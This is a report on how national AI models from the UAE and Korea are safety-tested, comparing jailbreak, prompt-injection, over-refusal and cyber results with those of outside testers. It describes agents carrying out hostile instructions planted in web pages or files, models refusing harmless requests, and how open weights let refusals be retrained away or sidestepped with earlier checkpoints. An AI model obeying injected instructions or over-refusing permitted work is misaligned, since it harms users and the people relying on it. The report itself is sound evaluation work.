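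The two versions' safety scores, 75 and about 94 percent, are not directly comparable. IFM calls both sets of results "Safety-4", but the four areas differ. Conversational robustness and jailbreak resistance had their own rows in 2025 but not in 2026. Truthfulness and societal alignment are new, and V2 scores above 97 percent on both.

MBZUAI says that V2 refuses 89.5 percent of requests to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), an improvement of "over 66%" on previous releases. That implies an earlier refusal rate of about 54 percent, which is hard to trace. The first K2 Think scored 47 percent on cyberattack help, which would make the improvement about 90 percent, so MBZUAI was presumably comparing V2 with some other result.

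MBZUAI also says K2 Think V2 has resolved the earlier model's over-refusal, its tendency to decline harmless requests, but the announcement gives no score for this. In IFM's later over-refusal tests, the base model, K2-V2, complied with only about 64 percent of harmless prompts. Further training may have fixed this in K2 Think V2, but the base model's result is a reason to publish a score.

MBZUAI's results apply only to the model's high reasoning-effort setting. Users can also choose low or medium, but according to the model card, nobody has tested those settings. The setting can matter for safety. When LG AI Research's first K-EXAONE ran without reasoning, its score fell from 96.1 to 88.4 on KGC-Safety, LG's own safety test, but rose from 89.9 to 91.6 on WildJailbreak, a public jailbreak test.

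### K2 Horizon in conversation

For its newest models, IFM ran a much larger evaluation that included other developers' models. The chat part of *K2-Horizon* has 88 English tests with up to 200 prompts each, for a total of 16,458 answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judged each answer by first identifying any harmful content in it and then comparing that content with the request. This order was meant to avoid marking a refusal as harmful because the request was harmful, or passing a harmful answer because it opened with a disclaimer.

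The largest K2 Horizon averages 0.901, exactly the same as K2-V2. The two models get there differently, though.

| Area | K2 Horizon 375B | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.918 | 0.967 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.828 | 0.911 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.800 | 0.637 |
| Average over all tests | 0.901 | 0.901 |

K2 Horizon is more helpful with harmless requests than K2-V2 but easier to misuse. It falls short of a perfect score for resisting jailbreaks by about two and a half times as much as K2-V2 does. The K2 Team advises against calling either model safer based on its average score, which is right, because the average treats an unnecessary refusal and a successful attack as equally bad. A ministry running a public chatbot might accept a greater risk of misuse in return for more helpful answers, but K2 Horizon is worse than K2-V2 for someone worried about misuse.

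The largest model handles most blunt harmful requests safely. It scores 0.976 on general harmful content and 1.000 on two older tests. Its lowest score for direct harm is 0.760, on requests for help with cyberattacks. That is well above the first K2 Think's 0.47 on a test of the same name, although IFM changed the number of prompts between the two evaluations and may have changed the judge. The model also declines about half of the harmless prompts in two especially difficult sets.

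These weaknesses are about the same at every size from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The K2 Team infers that they come from the training recipe, so one change to the recipe could improve all six models.

The K2 Team acknowledges that the chat scores are probably too high. It used a fixed list of known attacks and tried each prompt once, whereas a real attacker can try again and adapt to the model's replies.

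### K2 Horizon as an agent

The K2 Team also tested how the model behaved when given tools. It ran 311 tasks from five existing benchmarks in isolated environments where the agent could use a browser, write code and change files. Every model used the same software, OpenCode, and attempted each task once.

Of the 311 tasks, 57 were harmless and measured usefulness. The other 254 were malicious. In 194 of them, the user asked directly for something harmful. In 40, the user's request was innocent but a web page, file or tool result contained hostile instructions (indirect prompt injection). The remaining 20 led the agent towards harm through a series of steps that each looked reasonable.

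For the direct and injected attacks, OpenAI's GPT-4o read the whole record and rated the harm from 0 (none) to 3 (a substantial or complete result). People graded the multi-step tasks. The K2 Team's main safety measure is the share of tasks rated below 2, meaning the agent gave no usable help.

| Share of tasks without usable harmful help | K2 Horizon 375B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
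|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (194) | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Prompt injection (40) | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Multi-step (20) | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| All malicious tasks (254) | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |

K2 Horizon gave usable help in 106 of the 254 malicious tasks. With this many tasks, each model's overall figure is uncertain by about plus or minus six percentage points. GLM-5.2 is clearly safer than K2 Horizon on this test, but the difference between K2 Horizon and Kimi K3 could be partly due to chance, and K2 Horizon differs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash by only one task. The K2 Team warns against using the multi-step results to rank the models.

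The prompt injection results are the most worrying for ordinary users, who can be harmed without doing anything wrong. K2 Horizon fully refused the hostile instructions in only one of 40 tasks and carried them out substantially or completely in 22. A public office that let this model read and act on incoming email would be vulnerable to attack by anyone who could email it.

The model's refusal score of 0.976 in chat was a poor guide to how it handled harmful actions. It fully refused 84.3 percent of direct requests in the general category, where the harmful intent is explicit. It refused 30 percent of requests for malicious work on files, compared with 85 percent for GLM-5.2, and 23 percent of requests to run malicious code. The K2 Team calls this shallow safety, meaning that the model reacts to the wording of an attack but often misses what a command would do.

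A model doesn't seem to need to give usable harmful help as often as K2 Horizon does to be useful. Kimi K3 gave such help less often and completed more of the harmless tasks, 89.5 percent compared with K2 Horizon's 86 percent. Neither model refused any of the harmless tasks.

Smaller models can look safe simply because they often fail to complete tasks. The 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon avoided usable harm in 59.1 percent of malicious tasks, about the same as the largest model, but it completed only 66.7 percent of the harmless ones. In the formula above, it had a lower $c$, which is not evidence of a better $r$.

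The K2 Team draws practical conclusions from these results, which IFM did not do for the earlier models. It considers the three largest models viable for chat, subject to further testing and external safeguards. For agents, it recommends human approval of consequential actions and restricted access to files and code. It says the results don't support unattended use at any size. But users can ignore this advice once the weights are public.

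The K2 Team also says it did not test the models for deception or persuasion, or test whether they could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tested the models only as released, not after retraining them to stop refusing.

### The Korean developers

LG AI Research reports two safety scores on the model card of K-EXAONE 2.0. The model scores 99.8 on KGC-Safety, which covers both Korean social norms and international standards, and 89.5 on ROK-Fortress, which covers geopolitically sensitive topics. In its announcement, LG AI Research highlights the average of the two scores, 94.6.

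The older K-EXAONE shows why one safety test isn't enough. It scored 96.1 on KGC-Safety but only 60.9 on ROK-Fortress. KGC-Safety scores have also now reached 99.8, which leaves almost no room to measure whether the next version is better, so LG will need harder questions.

A developer's own test may also favour its own model. The first K-EXAONE beat GPT-OSS 120B on LG's KGC-Safety test, 96.1 to 92.5, but lost to it on the public WildJailbreak test, 89.9 to 98.2. This could happen without any impropriety by LG, since a company naturally trains for the risks it chooses to measure. The K-EXAONE 2.0 model card has no WildJailbreak score, so it doesn't show whether LG has closed the gap on that test.

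The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes SK Telecom's safety training at length. The company sorted English and Korean prompts into 50 combinations of subject and task, wrote a safety specification for each combination, and generated example answers that followed it. It then removed examples that were unsafe or that refused too readily. The final set contains 82,860 safety examples, about 0.9 percent of the examples used in supervised fine-tuning.

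SK Telecom also used reinforcement learning to make the model safer. A language model judged answers to hostile prompts on nine dimensions, including hate, illegal activity and how informative the answer was. The training rewarded safe and useful answers rather than refusals in themselves, and it was done with reasoning on and off in roughly equal amounts.

This is a thoughtful method, but none of the six categories in SK Telecom's evaluation is safety (they are mathematics, Korean, code, science and knowledge, general, and agents). The seven categories in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the previous model, don't include safety either. The company already has hostile prompts and a judge from training, so it could hold back some of the prompts and publish a score on them with little extra work. It would also need a different judge, because a model can learn to give answers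 that the training judge scores highly.

### Tests for local risks

A national developer has one advantage in safety testing because it knows what is dangerous or sensitive in its own country. Global benchmarks are mostly in English and would miss a scam that depends on Korean rental contracts.

Scores on KGC-Safety give some evidence that a model can be very safe in general and still handle local subjects less well. Wizwand's *Safety Evaluation on KGC-SAFETY (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, breaks the scores down by category. GPT-OSS 120B and the first K-EXAONE tie at 96.9 on social safety, but on "Korean sensitivity" GPT-OSS scores 86.3 and K-EXAONE 94.3.

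IFM wrote four tests about the UAE, each with 200 questions. The first contains hostile requests about UAE organisations and people, including government bodies, charities, critical infrastructure and members of the royal family. K2 Horizon refused 99.5 percent of them, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96 percent, a difference of seven prompts. The K2 Team suggests, plausibly, that the other models did not recognise some requests as harmful without regional context.

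A high refusal rate on questions about a government and a royal family is good only if the questions are harmful. The score counts a refusal to help someone stalk a minister the same as a refusal to discuss the minister's record, which protects the government that pays for the model. Outsiders would need to read the prompts to tell which kind of refusal was measured.

The second UAE test partly addresses this. It uses leading questions on the same kinds of subject, and the best response is a balanced answer. K2 Horizon declined 12 percent of these questions and answered 71 percent with full neutrality. K2-V2 scored higher on the combined neutrality measure, 0.856 against 0.818, but only because it declined 29.5 percent of the questions and the measure counts a refusal as balanced. This makes the measure a poor way to check a state-backed model for political bias.

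The other two tests measure knowledge of the UAE. K2 Horizon came second to Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on both. On questions about the country's leadership, it scored 66.5 percent and Kimi K3 scored 77.9. IFM took those questions from a private collection, so it is unlikely that any model was trained on them, but outsiders cannot check the answers.

MBZUAI says it also tested K2 Think V2 for regional and cultural risks, but the model's summary table has no row for them. K2 Horizon's 88 general chat tests are all in English, and the K2 Team gives no separate Arabic safety score. This is a significant omission for a model from an Arabic-speaking country, because safety training in one language does not always carry over to another.

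Korean researchers outside the three remaining contest teams have built a test that the teams could use. The telecoms company KT and Korea University developed *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a multimodal test of Korean cultural risks. Its subjects include rental fraud and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. About 40 percent of the funding came from the science ministry that runs the contest. The researchers also adapted their method to Japanese in a pilot, which suggests that other countries could use it to build local tests.

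These tests mostly cover culture and politics. None of the published descriptions includes a test of whether a model follows a particular country's law, such as its rules on personal data or defamation, though a government planning to use the model in public services would presumably want one.

### The results side by side

| Model | What the developer tested | Languages | Result | Missing from the published results |
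|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think | 23 public refusal and attack tests | No breakdown, except one multilingual jailbreak test | 0.75 average; 0.47 on cyberattack help | Comparison with other models |
| K2 Think V2 | Four areas, plus regional risks | No breakdown in the summary | 97 to 98% in three areas, 83% in the fourth | Regional scores and a release threshold, in the announcement and model card |
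| K2 Horizon 375B | 88 chat tests, four UAE tests, 311 agent tasks | English for the 88 chat tests | 0.901 chat average; usable harmful help in 42% of malicious agent tasks | Weapons-related capability; tests after retraining |
| K-EXAONE | WildJailbreak, KGC-Safety, later ROK-Fortress | No breakdown by language | 89.9, 96.1 and 60.9 | Scores by language |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | KGC-Safety, ROK-Fortress | No breakdown on the model card | 99.8 and 89.5 | Dangerous capabilities and tests after retraining, on the model card |
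| A.X K1 | No safety category among seven | – | – | A safety category |
| A.X K2 | No safety category among six | Safety training in English and Korean | – | A safety category |

The scores in different rows are not comparable because each developer chose its own questions and judge, and IFM changed its categories between the first two K2 Think models. Scores can be compared fairly only when models are given the same test under the same conditions, as in IFM's agent evaluation.

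### How much does the missing evidence matter?

The main objection to all these results is that refusal rates are weak evidence of what a downloaded model can do. Readers can run a limited test of this with IFM's agent data by setting aside the tasks that the model fully refused and checking how often it gave usable harmful help on the rest. The counts below are calculated from the K2 Team's percentages for the 194 direct requests.

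| Model | Fully refused | Not fully refused | Of these, gave usable harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Horizon 375B | 113 | 81 | 66 (81%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 139 | 55 | 44 (80%) |
| Kimi K3 | 135 | 59 | 49 (83%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 114 | 80 | 67 (84%) |

The last column is almost the same for all four models. GLM-5.2 looks safest in IFM's results because it refuses more often, and there is no sign that it is less able to do harm. Removing the refusals from all four models would probably eliminate most of the differences in safety. The last column supports the objection, but it is only a rough estimate of $c$, because the tasks a model refused may have been harder than the ones it attempted, and the tasks come from public benchmarks that don't represent the most serious attacks.

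Some of the K2 Horizon checkpoints that IFM publishes come from before the model learned most of its final behaviour. Someone who wants a version that refuses less could try one of these instead of retraining the model. The K2 Team's safety results don't cover these checkpoints, so readers can't tell from the report how capable they are or how readily they comply with requests.

Developers can reasonably reply that a model behind the frontier adds little risk. The relevant risk is the extra harm a release makes possible, and an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains almost nothing from a weaker one. The right comparison is with other open-weight models, because the best closed models stay behind their developers' safeguards.

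An attacker would have little reason to choose K-EXAONE 2.0 over the downloadable DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is more capable and, on ROK-Fortress, less safe. By LG's own account, K-EXAONE 2.0 scores 43.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 64.0 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model scores only 47.6 on ROK-Fortress. The same argument applies to the first K2 Think, which was behind larger open models on coding when IFM released it.

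The argument that a model adds little risk because it is behind others is less convincing for K2 Horizon. The K2 Team says its largest model ranks first or second on most agent and coding tests against four open-weight models released at about the same time. IFM can't fairly advertise a model as one of the best available and also dismiss its risks because it is behind. GLM-5.2 still scores higher on Terminal-Bench, so K2 Horizon may well add little risk, but the margin is small enough that someone should measure how much it adds.

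K2 Horizon is weakest at expert-level science, so the lack of a biological weapons test is probably less serious than it sounds, though general science scores are an imperfect guide to this risk. Such tests also need specialists and careful handling of dangerous information, which a university institute may not be able to provide. Cyberattacks are a greater concern because K2 Horizon is strongest at coding and computer use and, among direct harms, it refuses requests for cyberattack help least reliably.

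IFM could run a cyber evaluation, because it already has isolated environments and agent software. It could retrain K2 Horizon and GLM-5.2 in the same way until neither refused, run both on the same hacking tasks, and publish the difference. If K2 Horizon did no better than GLM-5.2, IFM would have direct evidence for the claim that its release adds little risk.

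## Who tests the models other than their makers?

Private firms and university researchers have tested models from national programmes, but no government testing institute appears to have published a test of one. The American and British institutes concentrate on leading commercial models, including open-weight ones from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Korea's institute has published results for only one model, from a company that the science ministry had turned down for its national contest.

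### A test the developer paid for

MBZUAI paid Artificial Analysis a fee to assess K2 Think V2 before its launch in January 2026, according to the Financial Times' *UAE launches ‘sovereign’ open AI model to counter Chinese rivals*. The newspaper doesn't give the amount or the terms. In its own announcement, MBZUAI calls the result an independent assessment and doesn't mention the fee.

K2 Think V2 scored four points higher on the firm's composite index than K2-V2, the model from which IFM trained it. MBZUAI attributes the gain largely to two results. The score for answering questions about long documents (long-context reasoning) rose from 33 to 53 percent. The hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, fell from 89 to 52 percent.

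The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. If it gives $W$ wrong answers and declines or only partly answers $D$ questions, the rate is

$$\frac{W}{W+D}$$

Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly. If the share of the other 80 that it answers wrongly falls from 89 to 52 percent, it gives about 42 wrong answers instead of 71 and declines to answer about 38 questions instead of nine. A model can therefore improve this much without learning any new facts. The improvement is still useful, because a wrong answer usually does more harm than an admission of ignorance. But MBZUAI also says K2 Think is reliable enough to help with investment decisions, which is hard to reconcile with its giving wrong answers to about half the questions it can't answer correctly.

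The fee is not a strong reason to doubt these numbers. Artificial Analysis tests all the major models, and its business would suffer if customers caught it inflating a score. Anyone with the hardware can also download K2 Think V2 and run similar tests. The firm rated the model about level overall with comparable open models from Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba, which isn't an especially flattering result.

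The bigger problem with payment is that it can affect which results the public sees. A client that gets its score before launch could keep a bad score private, or have several versions tested and release the best. There is no evidence that MBZUAI did either, but readers can't rule it out without knowing the terms. Developers could easily fix this by disclosing the fee, how many versions the firm tested and whether they had the right to withhold the results.

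Payment can also affect how a tester describes a result. Micah Hill-Smith, the firm's chief executive, told the Financial Times K2 Think V2 was the most intelligent model at its level of openness. Jasper Dekoninck of ETH Zurich, who had no such client relationship to protect, said leading this category was a less significant milestone because so few models meet its criteria. Both statements can be true, but Dekoninck's is more useful to a buyer.

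Artificial Analysis also supplied the index that South Korea's ministry used for a quarter of the marks in its contest. LG's first K-EXAONE scored 32 points on the index, placing seventh among open-weight models worldwide, according to Digital Today. Two national programmes therefore rely on the same private company for their best-known outside scores, and any weakness in its index affects both. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) warns that reducing the gap between open and closed models to a single number hides which capabilities differ.

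### What open weights allow

Researchers who have a model's weights don't need the developer's permission to test it. ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, for example, didn't need permission when it reran the first K2 Think. Researchers can also write their own questions, repeat a test as often as they like, examine the model's internal calculations or retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't see the questions, withdraw access or swap in a better version without telling them.

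The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works in the same way. For the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. They first reproduced the developer's scores on two public tests to check that they had set the model up correctly. The model scored 5 to 10 percent lower in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so an outsider who gets a lower score than the developer may have set it up incorrectly.

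Testing is harder before the weights come out. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before the planned release of its weights. The way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber capability on a single 41-task benchmark (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

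Researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether a developer trained on the test questions. They can write new questions and see whether the score drops, but a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder. Nor can they use the weights alone to trace a political slant to its source, which might be the choice of training text or the later safety training. IFM's data release makes both problems easier to study for the K2 models than for the Korean ones. Dekoninck said that IFM's checks for test questions in the data had addressed some of his earlier concerns.

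### The American evaluations

CAISI tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to study leading models from China and publish the results. It has no similar instruction for models from Abu Dhabi or Seoul.

In September 2025, CAISI published its first large comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in the material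 they were working with.

The politics around this evaluation made it easy to distrust. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees CAISI, said it showed that "American AI dominates". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, noted that CAISI's own claims were much more modest. CAISI called the results preliminary, acknowledged limits in its methods and said it was not asserting that any model was superior in general. The open-source developer Eric Hartford called the evaluation a political hit piece and pointed out that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the models. He objected mostly to the motive and framing, which doesn't show that the measurements were wrong.

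CAISI's later work also gives some reason to think it reports results even when they favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1 on SMT 2025, a mathematics test, ahead of GPT-5 at 91.8, but only 40.0 on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, against GPT-5's 73.5.

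CAISI also asked Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of this agreement, which is a good reason to test K2 Horizon on Emirati politics in Arabic as well as English.

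### How far behind was DeepSeek?

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. By DeepSeek's own figures, the lag was about two months. Nobody has made this comparison for a model from a national programme, so it is unclear whether the scores those developers report would be any closer to an outside tester's results.

To combine its benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The chance that the model solves the task is

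$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260. At those scores, if GPT-5.5 has a 90 percent chance of solving a task, DeepSeek has about a 40 percent chance.

In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) argue that three of the nine benchmarks explain the size of the gap. One is CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI ran only part of it for DeepSeek and estimated the rest. Another is PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language. The third is ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard.

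CAISI's weighting supports their argument. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, then weighted the benchmarks within each area equally. The hacking puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test in their area, so each counted for a fifth of the total. PortBench shared software engineering with one other test, so it counted for a tenth. Together the three made up about half the total. DeepSeek was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 and 34 behind on PortBench, but no more than six behind on any science or mathematics test.

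This does not mean that the eight-month figure is biased. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and the private ones are valuable because developers can't train on them. Many public tests are also too easy to show differences between these models. But Epoch AI's index, which applies a similar statistical method to other benchmarks, shows a gap of three to seven months, so a single figure overstates how precisely the gap is known.

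Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI ran its agents in simple software with a fixed token limit, when developers train their models for more elaborate tools. This could matter a lot, since K2 Horizon's Terminal-Bench score rose by 24 points after IFM trained it with the software used in that test. Lambert thinks closed models are further ahead of open ones than Brand thinks they are.

### The British study

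In July 2026, UK AISI published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyberattacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were candidates for the most capable open-weight model in this field.

In the first part of the study, each model had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The second part used simulated computer networks. In the main one, The Last Ones, a model has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The testers ran each model ten times and counted the steps it completed.

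UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of the open model that matched it. The next table shows UK AISI's results alongside CAISI's.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Test | Closest match | Lag |
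|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
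| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber skills, which makes that result more convincing. DeepSeek's result on the simulated network falls outside the headline range, because the model did worse than one released seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than separate tasks. The networks also have no defenders. UK AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

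The gap also changes quickly. Within weeks, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

No published result shows how K2 Horizon would score on either institute's tests. IFM compared it with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but results from different testers are hard to reconcile. In IFM's test, GLM-5.2 gave usable harmful help in 45 percent of tasks that contained hostile instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none hijacked it. The testers used different tasks and software, and either difference could explain the disagreement. A reader therefore can't compare K2 Horizon's 62.5 percent in IFM's test with CAISI's results for other models.

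Even the government tests of GLM-5.2 did not cover a version with the refusals removed, although open weights make it possible to remove them. CAISI says its safeguard results show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompting. It found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but none of the ten tasks in which it had to build a working exploit.

### Korea's institute and the international network

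South Korea's AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models by August 2026, all after release, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026). The institute has published results only for Kanana, from the Korean internet company Kakao. The ministry has not said which other models the institute tested, so the 42 may include contest models.

The institute evaluated Kanana in December 2025 with the ministry and TTA, a Korean telecommunications standards body. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana Essence 1.5 scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Edaily, a Korean business newspaper, describes the two foreign models as similar in size to Kanana. Both were also more than a year old, so they were fairly easy to outscore.

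The ministry defended its record by saying that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models, and that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States. This undercounts other institutes' work, since UK AISI had published its own study of open-weight models the month before. A better defence would be that the Korea AI Safety Institute is still building its methods. Its *AI Safety Assessment* lists help with chemical and biological weapons and evasion of human control among the risks the institute wants to evaluate, but outsiders can't tell from the published Kanana result how the contest models would do on either.

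Korea has no formal channel for testing models before release, which matters most for open-weight models. In August, US officials and companies discussed giving government testers up to 30 days of access to the most powerful closed models. They also discussed leaving out open-weight models.

South Korea also belongs to an international network of government testing institutes, which has run three joint exercises. One tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and South Korea, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France and Kenya took part (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). It aimed partly to see whether results change with the language and partly to compare AI judges with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

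The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the cybersecurity tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* describes the longer-term goal as a common approach to testing leading models for safety in many languages.

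These exercises were meant to improve testing methods, so they aren't a safety check on any country's model, but they are the closest thing to a shared testing service that national programmes could use. No Arabic-speaking country, including the United Arab Emirates, is on the list of participants, so the network may lack people who can judge Arabic answers.

### Why small programmes go untested, and what testing would cost

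Outside testers choose models for reasons that tend to exclude small national ones. CAISI looks for Chinese competitors, and UK AISI for the most dangerous open model. Academics get more attention for testing a famous model than one that few people use. These priorities make sense if the worry is a major cyberattack, since a weak model adds little to what attackers already have, but they work badly for risks that depend on where a government uses the model. A small model that answers questions about benefits or translates court documents can do harm even if it is far less capable than the best models.

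The computing cost is too low to justify leaving these models out. UK AISI estimates that one long run on The Last Ones costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so ten runs cost $460 and about $12 respectively. Its 70 separate tasks, with five attempts each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, use at most 875 million tokens, which would cost about $400 for GLM-5.2 at the same price per token as the long runs. Both tests together would therefore cost less than $900 for GLM-5.2, although UK AISI used other hosting companies and may have paid a different amount.

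Testing a model costs more when no cheap online service runs it, because the tester has to host it. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters, so it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory if each parameter takes one byte, which fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors. Korean officials estimated that about 1,000 of these processors would cost $27 million over six months for the contest, or roughly $6 per processor per hour. At that rate, renting the server for a week would cost about $8,300.

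Most of the expense is in building the tests. Security experts have to design the simulated networks, and native speakers have to write the questions and check the AI judge's decisions. If a test costs $F$ to build and $v$ to run on each model, and $n$ programmes share it, each programme pays

$$\frac{F}{n}+v$$

If a good set of tests cost $1 million to build and took one week to run on the rented server, a single programme would pay a little over $1 million, while ten programmes sharing them would pay about $108,000 each. The $1 million is only illustrative, but sharing saves a lot whenever tests cost much more to build than to run. Each country would still need some questions of its own for local risks.

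A common fund would also reduce the problem with paid assessments, as long as the tester published every result and no single developer could cancel the tester's contract. The governments involved would have to accept bad publicity for models they had paid for, which may be harder than finding the money. Testing could start before they all agree, because UK AISI and CAISI already have private tests and servers, and anyone can download K2 Horizon's weights.

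## What should be released along with the weights?

A developer should publish enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, search its training data and tell which version of the model each result describes. It should also publish what it knows about the model's weaknesses. IFM comes closest with K2 Horizon, although part of that model's training data is missing. The main openness standards don't help much with safety, because four of the five have no separate requirement for safety results.

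### What the standards count

The Model Openness Framework, from the Linux Foundation's AI arm, sorts releases into three classes. Class III, the lowest, requires the final weights, the architecture and basic documents such as a technical report, evaluation results and descriptions of the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I adds the training data, the code that prepared it and intermediate checkpoints. Each part also needs a suitable open licence.

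The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a pass-or-fail definition of open-source AI in 2024. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a qualifying system. The developer must publish the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but does not have to publish all the data itself.

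The European Open Source AI Index grades 14 features of each model as open, partly open or closed. It grades the base model's data and weights separately from those of the finished model, so fine-tuning an undocumented base model doesn't hide the missing information. Artificial Analysis's Openness Index scores each model on both how freely people can obtain and use it and how much its developer discloses about data and methods.

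Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for releasing the weights. Of these indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its distribution and use.

| Standard | How it grades | What it covers | Safety results |
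|---|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework | Three classes | Weights, code, data, documents and their licences | No separate requirement |
| Open Source Initiative's definition | Pass or fail | Weights, code and information about the data | No requirement |
| European Open Source AI Index | 14 features, each in three grades | Availability, documentation and access | No separate feature |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Score out of 100 | Development, release, risks and use | Several indicators |
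| Artificial Analysis Openness Index | One combined score | Access, licence, data and methods | No separate component |

A company can release its weights and still disclose little else. Wan and colleagues found that IBM and AI21 Labs, which publish the weights of their flagship models, averaged 81 points for disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also publish theirs but averaged 30. The average for all 13 companies scored was about 41.

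That average was 58 a year earlier, but companies may not have become that much more secretive. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team also made several indicators harder to meet and changed which companies it scored. Some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

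None of the 13 companies was scored for a national programme's model, so nobody knows how K2 Horizon or the Korean contest models would score. Some indicators would suit national models well, such as the one covering the five largest government contracts to use the model, which taxpayers might reasonably want to know about. Others fit badly, because a developer can't count or police the uses of a model that people run on their own machines.

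### High scores without safety results

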